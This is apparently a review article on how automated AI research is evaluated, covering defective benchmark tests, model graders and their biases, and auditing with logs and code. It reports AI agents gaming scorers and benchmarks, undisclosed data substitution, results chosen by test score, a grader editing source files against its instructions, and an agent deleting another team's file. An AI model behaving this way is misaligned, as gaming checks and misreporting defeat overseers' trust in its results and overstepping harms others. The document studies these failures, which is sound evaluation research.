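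The 0.97 is therefore poor evidence of how well the method works elsewhere. To find out, the team tested two of the agents' ideas on datasets of maths and coding problems, allowing new settings but no changes to the method. The best idea worked on both. The second worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained answers, which were much worse for code. The team also tried one of the top ideas in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4. Its half-point gain was within the noise, though the team suspects its own implementation was at fault.

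A held-out test can't expose a shortcut that also works on the held-out data. Agents that worked directly on the maths and coding datasets found such shortcuts, for example choosing the most frequent answer to a maths problem, which is often correct. Each dataset had a second test set of harder or otherwise different problems, but the shortcuts worked there too. None of the shortcuts had been predicted, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

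*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) follows this advice more closely. In the study, agents trained small models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. For each kind, the agents optimised three to five benchmarks together, and the operating system blocked their access to one more. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark in all ten cases. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over.

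Chen and colleagues then used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and treated it as a validation set thereafter. They finally tested the chosen methods on an open-ended audit that they had not used to make any choice. The methods did better than the untrained models in almost every case. The agents' best scores also beat those of ideas from experienced researchers. But each of the agents' best scores was the highest of roughly 150, which Chen and colleagues say biases it upwards, and the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

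The same study shows that a test with too few items can miss drops in performance. To prevent the training from damaging other abilities, the evaluator rejected any model whose 95% confidence interval fell entirely below the original model's on any of three general benchmarks. With 200 to 300 items per benchmark, this check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every one of these models passed.

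### When the answer key is wrong

The tests discussed so far were correct, but some of those in SciCode, a benchmark of research problems that models solve by writing scientific code, were not. Each problem has several steps, and numerical tests compare the output of each step with a stored answer. By mid-2026 the best models had stalled at solving around 60% of steps. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had specialists rework all 65 test problems for *SciCode-Verified* and found 263 defects, 192 of which made the tests reject correct solutions.

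The most common defect was a test that enforced a convention the task had not specified. In one problem, the model has to split a matrix into two factors, Q and R. Flipping the sign of Q's last column and of R's last diagonal entry leaves their product unchanged, so both versions are correct, but the test accepted only one. Other stored answers were wrong, depended on one particular sequence of random numbers, or had a tolerance too tight for the method. Recognising 150 of the 192 defects required knowledge of the physics or mathematics.

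SciCode counts a problem as solved only if every step passes, which magnifies the damage. If each of four tests wrongly rejected a fifth of correct answers, a model that solved every step would pass all four only 41% of the time. After the corrections, the share of steps that twelve models solved rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and the share of whole problems from 9–27% to 69–92%. The ranking changed too:

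| Model | Problems solved, original | Problems solved, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.2% | 87.5% |

The team dropped one problem that had no unique answer, which left 64. With that many problems, a score near 80% has a standard error of 5 points, so only the larger differences in the table mean much. Some corrections added information to the task, and it is a matter of judgement whether an addition supplies a missing specification or gives a hint. Hu and colleagues had a second specialist check every change. For the four models they examined in detail, they traced every newly passed step to a recorded correction.

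The team found only 8 tests that were too lenient. This may be an undercount, because wrong solutions that pass a test usually go unnoticed, whereas someone has a reason to complain when a correct solution fails.

Defective tests also distort measurements of other checks. Dong used SciCode's tests as the ground truth for evaluating a model grader that read each solution once, without the tests. The grader flagged 61.7% of the solutions that failed and 19.8% of those that passed. Dong notes that some of the failed solutions may be correct code. If 30% of them were, and the grader flagged these at the same 19.8% rate as the solutions that passed, its recall on the faulty code would be about 80%, not 62%.

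*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The team had first marked several of these 49 answers wrong, but on rechecking, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answer was right each time. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks, and found broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

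Chandra and colleagues avoided one source of error by asking for numbers rather than formulas. A formula can take many equivalent forms, and matching them might have required a language model as judge. Numbers still depend on conventions, though, and after the final runs an automated analysis found two questions that hadn't fully specified which conventions to use. The team widened the answer key to allow for the ones the agents had chosen.

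Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the key can raise a score but never lower it. If an expert and an agent both take the same wrong formula from a published paper, their answers match and nobody rechecks them. An auditor who wants an unbiased estimate of the key's error rate should also have someone rework a random sample of the answers that matched.

### Evaluator exploits

An evaluator exploit is a solution that scores well by using a flaw in the scoring code rather than by solving the task. Held-out data gives no protection if the agent can alter the scorer, because the score no longer depends on the data.

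Measured cheating rates vary widely between models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 gamed the evaluation in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists further tracker results of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

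Gray Swan's cheating rates cover more than evaluator exploits. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests in which cheating also includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The deletion was a serious fault, but it involved no flaw in a scorer. The rates therefore can't be compared directly with METR's or used as the share of research results inflated by exploits.

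The true rates may also be higher than reported. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search the records of test runs for cheating. It adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms, tested it on cheating that people had already identified, and presents its results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm every successful case that its own tool detected. This check can remove false alarms but can't find cases the tool missed, and NIST warns that there may be some.

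Chen and colleagues flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents produced, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, the agents had altered nothing and had re-run the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. This exploits the selection effect and works even when the code has no flaws.

A low rate of exploits per run can still matter a great deal when someone keeps only the best result. If 0.7% of runs contain an exploit, and an exploit always outscores honest work, the best of 100 runs is an exploit with probability 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. Cheating was much less successful in Chen and colleagues' study, where only one of the 39 flagged methods reached the top three for its task, and that one was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

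Running the scorer where the agent can't change it, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues did, prevents tampering but doesn't help if the scorer itself has a flaw, such as a test that accepts an empty answer. To catch such a flaw, the evaluator can score the winner again with a second program written by someone else, which is unlikely to have the same flaw.

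## How model graders score research and how far experts agree

No script can judge whether the review-sorting paper's comparison is fair or its explanation clear, though one can average its accuracy scores. Developers often use a model grader for such questions, sometimes for their main result. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) rely on one in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* to support the claim that their system, PaperClaw, writes strong papers. How well the grader supports that claim depends on how it scores papers and how often experts would agree with its scores.

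### Forms of model grading

The simplest form of model grading is a single score, like the 6 out of 10 that the review-sorting paper received. The score depends partly on the scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared human and model ratings on three scales and found the closest agreement on a scale from 0 to 5. The score also depends on chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found low agreement between a model's ratings when it received the same prompt several times.

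In a pairwise comparison, the grader reads two papers and picks the better one. This avoids the need to score papers on an absolute scale, but it yields only a ranking, so when both papers are unsound, one of them still wins.

A grader with a rubric marks criteria one by one, and code usually combines the marks. A majority vote combines the verdicts of several runs or models. An agentic grader opens files itself, so it can look in the code for details such as training time instead of relying on the paper's description. Designers often combine these methods, for example by having an agent mark a rubric four times and taking the majority verdict on each criterion.

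### Adding up a rubric

Suppose a rubric for the review-sorting paper has three criteria. Equal training time for both classifiers has a weight of 2, while reporting all five runs and limiting the claim to one shop's reviews have a weight of 1 each. If the grader gives marks of 1, 0 and 0.5, the score is

(2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 2.5 / 4 = 0.625.

With marks of 0, 1 and 1, the paper would still score 0.5, even though unequal training time makes its comparison worthless. Averaging lets minor strengths offset a fatal flaw. A designer can prevent this by failing any paper that misses an essential criterion.

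Model graders also agree less with humans when they can give half marks. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested graders on reports by AI research agents and measured their agreement with humans by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 for pass/fail marks and about 0.2 lower when graders could also give half marks. Part of that drop occurs because three possible marks leave more room for disagreement than two.

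It also matters whether the model or code computes the final verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that graders' overall verdicts on one popular benchmark departed badly from their rubrics. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), for example, a grader correctly flagged a planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases but didn't lower the relevant score as far as its rubric required. In 17 of 23 cases it also rounded the overall mean up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. The paper recommends that models list faults and that code compute the verdict from the list.

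### PaperBench and the test of its grader

The best-known rubrics for AI research come from OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference without using the original code. Two research engineers drafted a rubric for each paper, and one of that paper's authors corrected it over several rounds. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part, and each rubric took weeks.

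Each rubric is a tree that starts from the paper's main contributions and splits them into smaller requirements, until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in a total of 8,316 requirements, which the grader marks pass or fail. Each branch then gets the weighted average of the scores below it, so a requirement with half the weight in a branch worth a quarter of the total counts for an eighth of the final score.

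Each requirement concerns whether the code implements something correctly, whether the code ran, or whether the output matches the paper's result. Before grading, the team re-runs each submission on a clean machine, which helps separate real output from numbers that the agent typed in. The grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, then marks every requirement separately.

To test the grader, the team had experts mark partial replications of five papers and compared several models with them:

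| Grader | F1 against expert marks | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need about 12 hours to grade each paper, at a cost of $1,200. The accuracy of o3-mini was 83%, so about one in six of its marks differed from the expert's. The test counts the experts' marks as correct, so it can't show how many of these differences were the experts' mistakes. It also contains no submissions written to fool the grader.

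The grader did best on matching results (0.94) and worst on judging code (0.72). This makes the benchmark's headline scores less reliable, because the best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned most of its credit on code. It scored 21.0% overall, but 35.4% on the code requirements, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on results.

Researchers have since reused a cheaper version that skips the re-run and grades only the code, for about $10 per paper. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for instance, used part of this version, still with o3-mini as the grader. The cheaper version keeps only the requirements on which the grader is weakest, and o1's scores on it correlated at only 0.48 with its scores on the full benchmark.

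Giving graders a rubric may matter more than using a better model. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small models with a rubric gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive models did. Without the rubric, scores rose and the graders agreed less. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained. In PaperBench, the published results serve a similar purpose, but new research has no equivalent.

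### Authors test a grader on open problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues released *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark covering research with no known answer, in October 2026. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions for success. Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. One edit replaced success on a "vast majority" of five test functions with success on at least four, a threshold a grader can check.

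Nine agents wrote a follow-up to each paper. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent, graded each of the 135 submissions four times, and a criterion counted as met if at least three of the four runs marked it as met. No submission met every criterion, and 114 failed the integrity checks, most often because the submitted paper didn't match its code.

Requiring an agent to meet every criterion magnifies the effect of marking errors, as SciCode's all-or-nothing scoring did, but such errors probably don't explain most of the failures here. Even when meeting 90% of the criteria was enough, the best agent met the scientists' conditions for success on only 27% of its papers.

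Lee and colleagues then asked the scientists to assess three AI-written follow-ups to each paper, in random order and without the agents' names. They split the answers into individual criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one and whether the grader had reached the same verdict. The paper's pooled percentages correspond to these counts:

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and grader agreed |
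|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the follow-up's goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Does it approach the original's quality and impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The grader matched every judgement about the goal, 78% of the weaknesses and 48% of the points about quality. In one case, a scientist objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The grader had confidently rated the same passages as substantive because they compared the method with its predecessors.

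These figures are similar to recall and provide little information about false alarms, so 41 out of 41 is weak evidence of how this grader would treat a good paper. In a fuller test, the scientists would also identify which of the grader's objections they reject.

### Position, length and familiar text

Some model graders have position bias, which means they favour the first or the second of two answers regardless of content. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders on about 541,000 judgements and showed them pairs of answers in both orders. For Qwen 3 8B, the favoured position won 69% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split. Evaluators can reduce this bias by running both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. The bias doesn't arise when a grader marks one paper against a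 rubric.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost none, with correlations between length and verdict below 0.011 for every grader. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested for it more directly in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* by adding harmless padding to answers, and they did find a bias. Their measure of it was 0.55 for the smallest grader and still about 0.13 for stronger ones. Natural differences in length may have little effect on verdicts even if deliberate padding changes them.

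The third known bias, self-preference, matters most for automated research, where the same model may write a paper and grade it. Studies that Ding and colleagues review connect it to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. If the model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N successive words of a text, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N).

Model graders give higher scores to text they recognise as their own and to text with low perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the words in a text, and it would be 5 if every word had a probability of 1/5. Models write by choosing words to which they assign high probability, so their own text usually has low perplexity for them. If low perplexity alone is enough to raise a score, removing the author's name won't prevent the bias, and a grader will also favour other models that write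 as it does. An agent that keeps revising a paper to raise its score from a grader in its own family may then improve the wording without improving the research.

*Into the Unknown* used its top-scoring agent, GPT-6 Astra, as the grader. The agent's lead may be real, but the scientists' test included none of GPT-6 Astra's papers, so it can't rule out self-preference.

### A repeatable grader can be wrong

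Evaluators sometimes justify using a grader by showing that it gives the same verdict twice, but a grader that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable and still useless. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) separates this consistency from agreement with humans. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a repeatability above 0.95 despite strong position bias.

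In a study by Lee and colleagues, two graders each marked 52 papers four times. Claude Opus 5.5 repeated its marks on individual criteria more often than GPT-6 Astra did, but it gave the same overall grade all four times for only 58% of papers, compared with 87% for Astra. A single changed mark can reverse an all-or-nothing grade, and Opus 5.5's marks seem to have changed more often on the criteria that decided the outcome. Astra's verdicts on whether papers were both honest and complete were also perfectly consistent, but only because it failed every paper every time.

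Raw agreement with experts can mislead too. If 90% of papers are sound, a grader that passes everything agrees with a perfect expert 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here observed agreement and chance agreement are both 90%, so κ is zero. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, Norman and colleagues' best grader had a raw agreement of 85% and a κ of 0.51. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap between those two figures, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a κ of 0.70, and the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

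A grader that does well on one task may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 graders on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness. Neither benchmark consists of research papers, so an auditor still needs a sample of papers that experts have scored.

### Juries, calibration and other developers' graders

A jury of graders helps if its members make different mistakes. Three graders that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a correct majority in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. On one benchmark, Yang and colleagues measured error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated runs of the same model. At a correlation of 0.7, their formula gives the jury an accuracy of 80.5%, barely better than one grader. Repeated runs can smooth out random variation, but not the model's biases.

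Juries that mixed models from several developers also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. The models may share training data, and in this experiment they were given the same prompt. On the coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026), graders from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on rubric items with a κ of 0.74 to 0.84. That suggests the criteria were clear, but some of the agreement could come from the models making the same mistakes.

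Using a grader from another developer is still a sensible precaution against self-preference, since it usually costs little. How much it helps depends on how differently the two models write and judge. Scores from the new grader may not be comparable with scores from the old one. A newer version of a model isn't necessarily a better grader either. Yang and colleagues found no reliable gain between successive releases of one model family.

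Calibration adjusts a grader's scores to match expert marks or attaches an error margin to them. If a grader gives papers one point too many on average, an auditor can correct the average with a labelled sample. But subtracting one point from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so papers in a familiar style keep any undue advantage. Ding and colleagues conclude that calibration shows how unreliable a grader is but adds no independent evidence. To get that evidence, they recommend a check that the research agent can't write itself, such as a test or a measurement.

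### When experts disagree too

Defenders of model grading reply that human experts aren't a perfect standard. On a set of technical questions, Yang and colleagues' best grader agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other (κ of 0.62 against 0.56). On another set, people agreed with each other much more than the best grader agreed with them (0.92 against 0.75). In *ResearchRubrics*, the best grader's agreement with people was at least 12 points below the best human agreement. Model graders have reached the human level on some tasks, but that level is easier to reach when people agree less with each other.

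The defenders also argue that model grading is needed in practice, because no program can measure how clear an explanation is or how promising an untested idea is. About half of the follow-ups in *Into the Unknown* were exploratory, with no single number to optimise. Grading a paper costs $66 with a model and $1,200 with an expert, so without model graders there would often be no detailed grading. Even an imperfect rubric mark can direct an expert to the criteria that need attention.

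Some of the evidence for graders is weaker than it appears. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people reviewed a grader's marks on AI-written research reports, and all five endorsed 88.6% of them. But they saw each mark and the reasoning behind it before deciding whether the mark was reasonable. People who marked the reports without seeing the grader's answers might have agreed with the grader less often.

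Stronger evidence comes from legal reasoning. In *BenGER* (2026), reviewers marked solutions to German law problems without seeing the model's marks. The model's average mark was within 0.01 points of theirs, and it disagreed with the reviewers no more than they disagreed with each other. But one grader met the paper's standard for replacing an expert on human-written solutions and failed it on model-written ones. The correlation with human marks for correct results fell from 0.76 to 0.62. That drop is especially concerning for audits of AI-generated research, where models write all the papers.

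## What a model grader sees: the paper, the logs, the code or a live run

A model grader can find a fault only if the material it reads contains some sign of it. Suppose the agent behind the review-sorting paper tried 40 ways of ordering the reviews and kept the one with the best test score. The paper might describe only that one. The logs would list all 40, the code would show that the agent chose by test score, and a run on fresh reviews might show that the gain disappears.

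### Four faults in two research systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how often faults of this kind occur in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source research systems that turn a task description into a finished paper. They then tested how well a model grader detects these faults.

The team invented a task because a system's language model might have memorised the answers to a well-known dataset. Each item is a string of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red", and accepts only strings that meet them all. Because the team wrote the rules and generated the data, it controlled the difficulty and knew what score an honest method could reach.

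The first fault was choosing easy benchmarks. Each system had to pick 4 of 20 datasets. Random names hid the datasets' difficulty, but in some runs the list gave the best previous score on each, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty tiers when the list included previous scores, and 18% when it didn't.

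The team tested for data leakage, the use of test data in training, by flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. With 30% flipped, a classifier that has learned the true rule scores 70%, so a much higher score suggests that it has learned the test labels. Neither system trained on the test data in its 20 runs. However, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four runs, because it had replaced the supplied data with a sample or with data it generated. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs and disclosed neither in its papers. The AI Scientist v2 also sometimes failed to disclose its substitutions.

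For metric misuse, the team needed two equally reasonable measures that could disagree. Both are weighted accuracies,

(w₁c₁ + … + w_Nc_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N),

where cᵢ is 1 if the classifier is right about string i and 0 otherwise. In one measure the weight wᵢ is the number of different shapes in the string, and in the other it is the number of different colours. Mislabelling 30% of the test strings with four shapes lowers the shape-weighted score more, to 68.0% against 71.5% for a simple baseline classifier. A system that wanted to look good would then report only the colour-weighted score.

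Neither system ever did this, but their choices were arbitrary. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether its score was the higher or the lower of the two. When the colour-weighted measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used substitutes such as training loss.

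The last fault was choosing what to report after seeing the test results. Both systems score several finished experiments and carry one forward. The team took sets of five experiments that ranked the same way on training, validation and test data, and then reversed the test scores. This should not have changed the choice, because test data should play no part in it. But the share of 200 trials in which Agent Laboratory picked the experiment with the best training and validation results fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. For The AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82% to 31.5%, and in 49% of trials it picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results, which now had the highest test score. Choosing by test score inflates reported results in the same way as picking the best of many candidates on one test set.

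### What logs and code add

For each of the four faults, Luo and colleagues assembled 100 projects with the fault and 100 without it. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the fault was present, giving it either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| Fault | Recall, paper alone | False-positive rate, paper alone | Recall, with logs and code | False-positive rate, with logs and code |
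|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting chosen after the fact | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the grader flagged faulty and sound projects almost equally often. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, and its F1 was 0.48. When it also had the logs and code, accuracy rose to 74% and F1 to 0.75. For comparison, if half the projects are faulty, a grader that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, with 50% precision and 100% recall.

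The 30% false-positive rate would be a serious problem in practice. If 10% of projects had a given fault, 22% of the grader's flags would be correct when it had the logs and code. When it had only the paper, 10.5% would be correct, hardly better than the 10% expected from picking projects at random.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of logs and code for some faults. The team planted faults that the systems rarely or never committed, such as data leakage and metric misuse. To plant leakage, it changed the code and edited the logs to match, but doesn't mention changing the paper. If the text stayed the same, nobody could have found the leak by reading it. Accuracy rose by 34.5 points for leakage and 24.5 for metric misuse, but only by 15 for benchmark choice and 16.5 for choosing what to report after the fact. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of logs from the benefit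 of code, because the grader received both or neither.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Most of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined would not currently meet that requirement.

### Searching without a named fault

The grader in this experiment knew which fault to look for and had rules for recognising it, but an auditor with a new paper usually has no such guidance. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a 2025 benchmark that tests models on this harder task, using 83 published papers with 91 known errors, each of which led to a correction or retraction.

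The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, so about 15 of every 16 objections it raised matched no known error. The other models scored close to zero. Across eight runs, models rarely found the same errors again, so it is hard to use repetition as a sign that an objection is sound. The measured precision may be somewhat too low, since published papers can contain errors that nobody has recorded.

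Graders seem to do much better on a short list of familiar mistakes. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes a classifier for known methodological pitfalls in security research that uses AI. Its accuracy was 90% to 100% for every pitfall except biased parameters. If a pitfall is rare, though, a classifier can miss most cases of it and still have high accuracy.

### Comparing the paper with its code

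A grader that has the code can compare it with what the paper describes. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 635 mismatches between papers and their code. People had reported 92 of them on GitHub or in reproduction studies, and GPT-5 created the other 543 by editing real code. In one of the reported mismatches, the code forces two quantities into the range from 0 to 1, but the paper's formula doesn't.

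The 22 models received the paper and the code and had to list every mismatch between them, without running anything. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7%). GPT-5 found 70% of the artificial ones, but it had an advantage there because it had written them.

What the models did report was mostly right. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked three models' reports by hand, including those that matched nothing in the dataset. They then pooled every confirmed mismatch, 129 in all:

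| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

The pool contains only mismatches that a person or one of these models had found, so true recall is probably lower. Precision is far higher than on SPOT. One likely reason is that a model can point to a sentence and a line of code that contradict each other. Another is that the hand check gave models credit for real mismatches that the dataset had missed.

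Steps that the paper describes but the code lacks were the easiest to find, and steps in the code that the paper never mentions were the hardest. If the review-sorting code dropped every review shorter than five words and the paper didn't mention this, the grader would have no sentence to compare with that line of code. It would have to identify that line as important among thousands of others.

Recall also fell as the paper and code got longer, and most of the leading models did worst on papers from 2025, which were largely missing from their training data. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych withheld the paper, the leading models still found about half as many real mismatches as they did with it. Some of the evidence was in the code's own documentation, but the models may also have memorized the papers from training. A paper that an agent has just written can't be in a grader's training data,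 so recall on AI-generated research could be lower than these scores suggest. But the tests on SPOT and SciCoQA predate the strongest current models, which may well find more.

### Running the code

Some faults appear only when someone runs the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a grader that runs experiments as well as reading about them. They tested it on 30 research outputs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. AI agents had produced 20 of the outputs, ten replicating earlier work and ten studying open questions. The other ten were published projects by human researchers.

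MechEvalAgent, which runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, divides the work among several agents. One checks whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree. Another repeats the experiment from the plan and code, without access to the report so that it can't copy the reported results. A separate agent then compares the outcomes. A further agent tests whether the finding also holds for a different model or new data. The agents fill in pass/fail checklists in three separate runs, and an item fails overall if it fails in any run.

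In one case, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but repeating the experiment gave 0.72. The original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. The human expert who assessed this project found nothing wrong.

Experts filled in the same checklists, and MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of items. Agreement fell to about 45% for two restricted versions, one that read only the report and one that could read the code but not run it. Both marked too many items as failed. Part of this drop is inevitable, because the checklist includes whether each block of code runs without error, and a grader that can't run the code has to guess.

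The experts recorded 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and reported 51 more, which Bai and colleagues count as issues the experts missed. If the experts' list were complete, all 51 would be false alarms and MechEvalAgent's precision would be 57%, so it matters a great deal how the 51 were confirmed.

The confirmation was fairly weak. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each output had only one assessor. After completing the checklist, that person rated MechEvalAgent's judgements from 1 to 5 for correctness, importance and completeness, and the averages were above 4.7. However, the raters could see the agent's reasoning, as in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, and they rated only one of the three runs. A failure in any run counts, so some of the 51 may come from runs that nobody rated.

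Some of the extra issues also reflect different readings of the checklist. For instance, MechEvalAgent marked repeated blocks of code as redundant where the experts did not. The 51 are probably a mixture of real faults and differences in interpretation. A second group of experts could have separated the two by judging each issue without knowing whether a person or the agent had raised it.

MechEvalAgent also missed 20 failures that the experts found. In one, a report presented a neuron's effect of +0.13 as applying to the whole task, but the figure came only from the translation part. The experts needed 2.2 hours per output on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for AI-generated work and about an hour for human projects.

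A grader that can run code can also change the evidence. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to files and tracked every change. The agent also occasionally ran selected functions instead of the exact code, or altered its copy of the code before running it. A grader's report that it reproduced an experiment is therefore weaker evidence than a re-run by a fixed script.

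### Finding evidence in a long record

A complete record can run to many thousands of lines, and a grader may overlook the one that matters. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested whether the organisation of the record makes a difference. Their research system, DiscoveryAgent, saves a checkpoint after every query, with a readable account of the request and its result. It also keeps a history of the code, with each change labelled by the round and query number that produced it.

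They compared its record with those of two other systems that had worked on the same problem, classifying stars whose brightness varies. Kosmos, an autonomous research system, left 50 folders of notebooks, transcripts and files. A general coding agent left everything in a single working directory.

The team took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them, but left the records unchanged. Some alterations inflated a number, while others removed a caveat or described a validation that had never happened. The team repeated this with five different selections of claims per system. An auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and code compared the labels with the list of alterations.

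With DiscoveryAgent's record, the auditor reached an F1 of 0.965. It did less well with the other two, and the gap widened when the team used the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6 as auditors. The missed alterations suggest why:

| Record | Alteration | Audits that caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Data coverage raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In a file that the summary only pointed to |
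| Kosmos | Confusion between two rare classes lowered from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | In a notebook's output, outside the main results table |
| Coding agent | Scores for rare classes inflated | 7 of 9 | In summaries that mixed several versions of the model |
| Coding agent | Warning about reuse of the validation set removed | 0 of 3 | Scattered across separate experiments |

Without any record, the auditor's F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent's claims, 0.135 for Kosmos's and 0.315 for the coding agent's. All three are far below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every claim. It probably flagged very few, since "uncertain" is a reasonable answer without evidence and didn't count as a detection.

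Organisation may not explain the whole difference between the systems. They had done different research and made different claims, so some alterations may have been harder to spot. Queen and colleagues had language models rate the difficulty of each alteration, and DiscoveryAgent still led among those of similar difficulty. Rearranging a single record in three ways would have isolated the effect of organisation better.

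All the planted faults were also contradictions between a report and an accurate record, so the experiment measures how well an auditor checks consistency. It doesn't test whether an auditor can detect fabrication when the record has been falsified to match the report.

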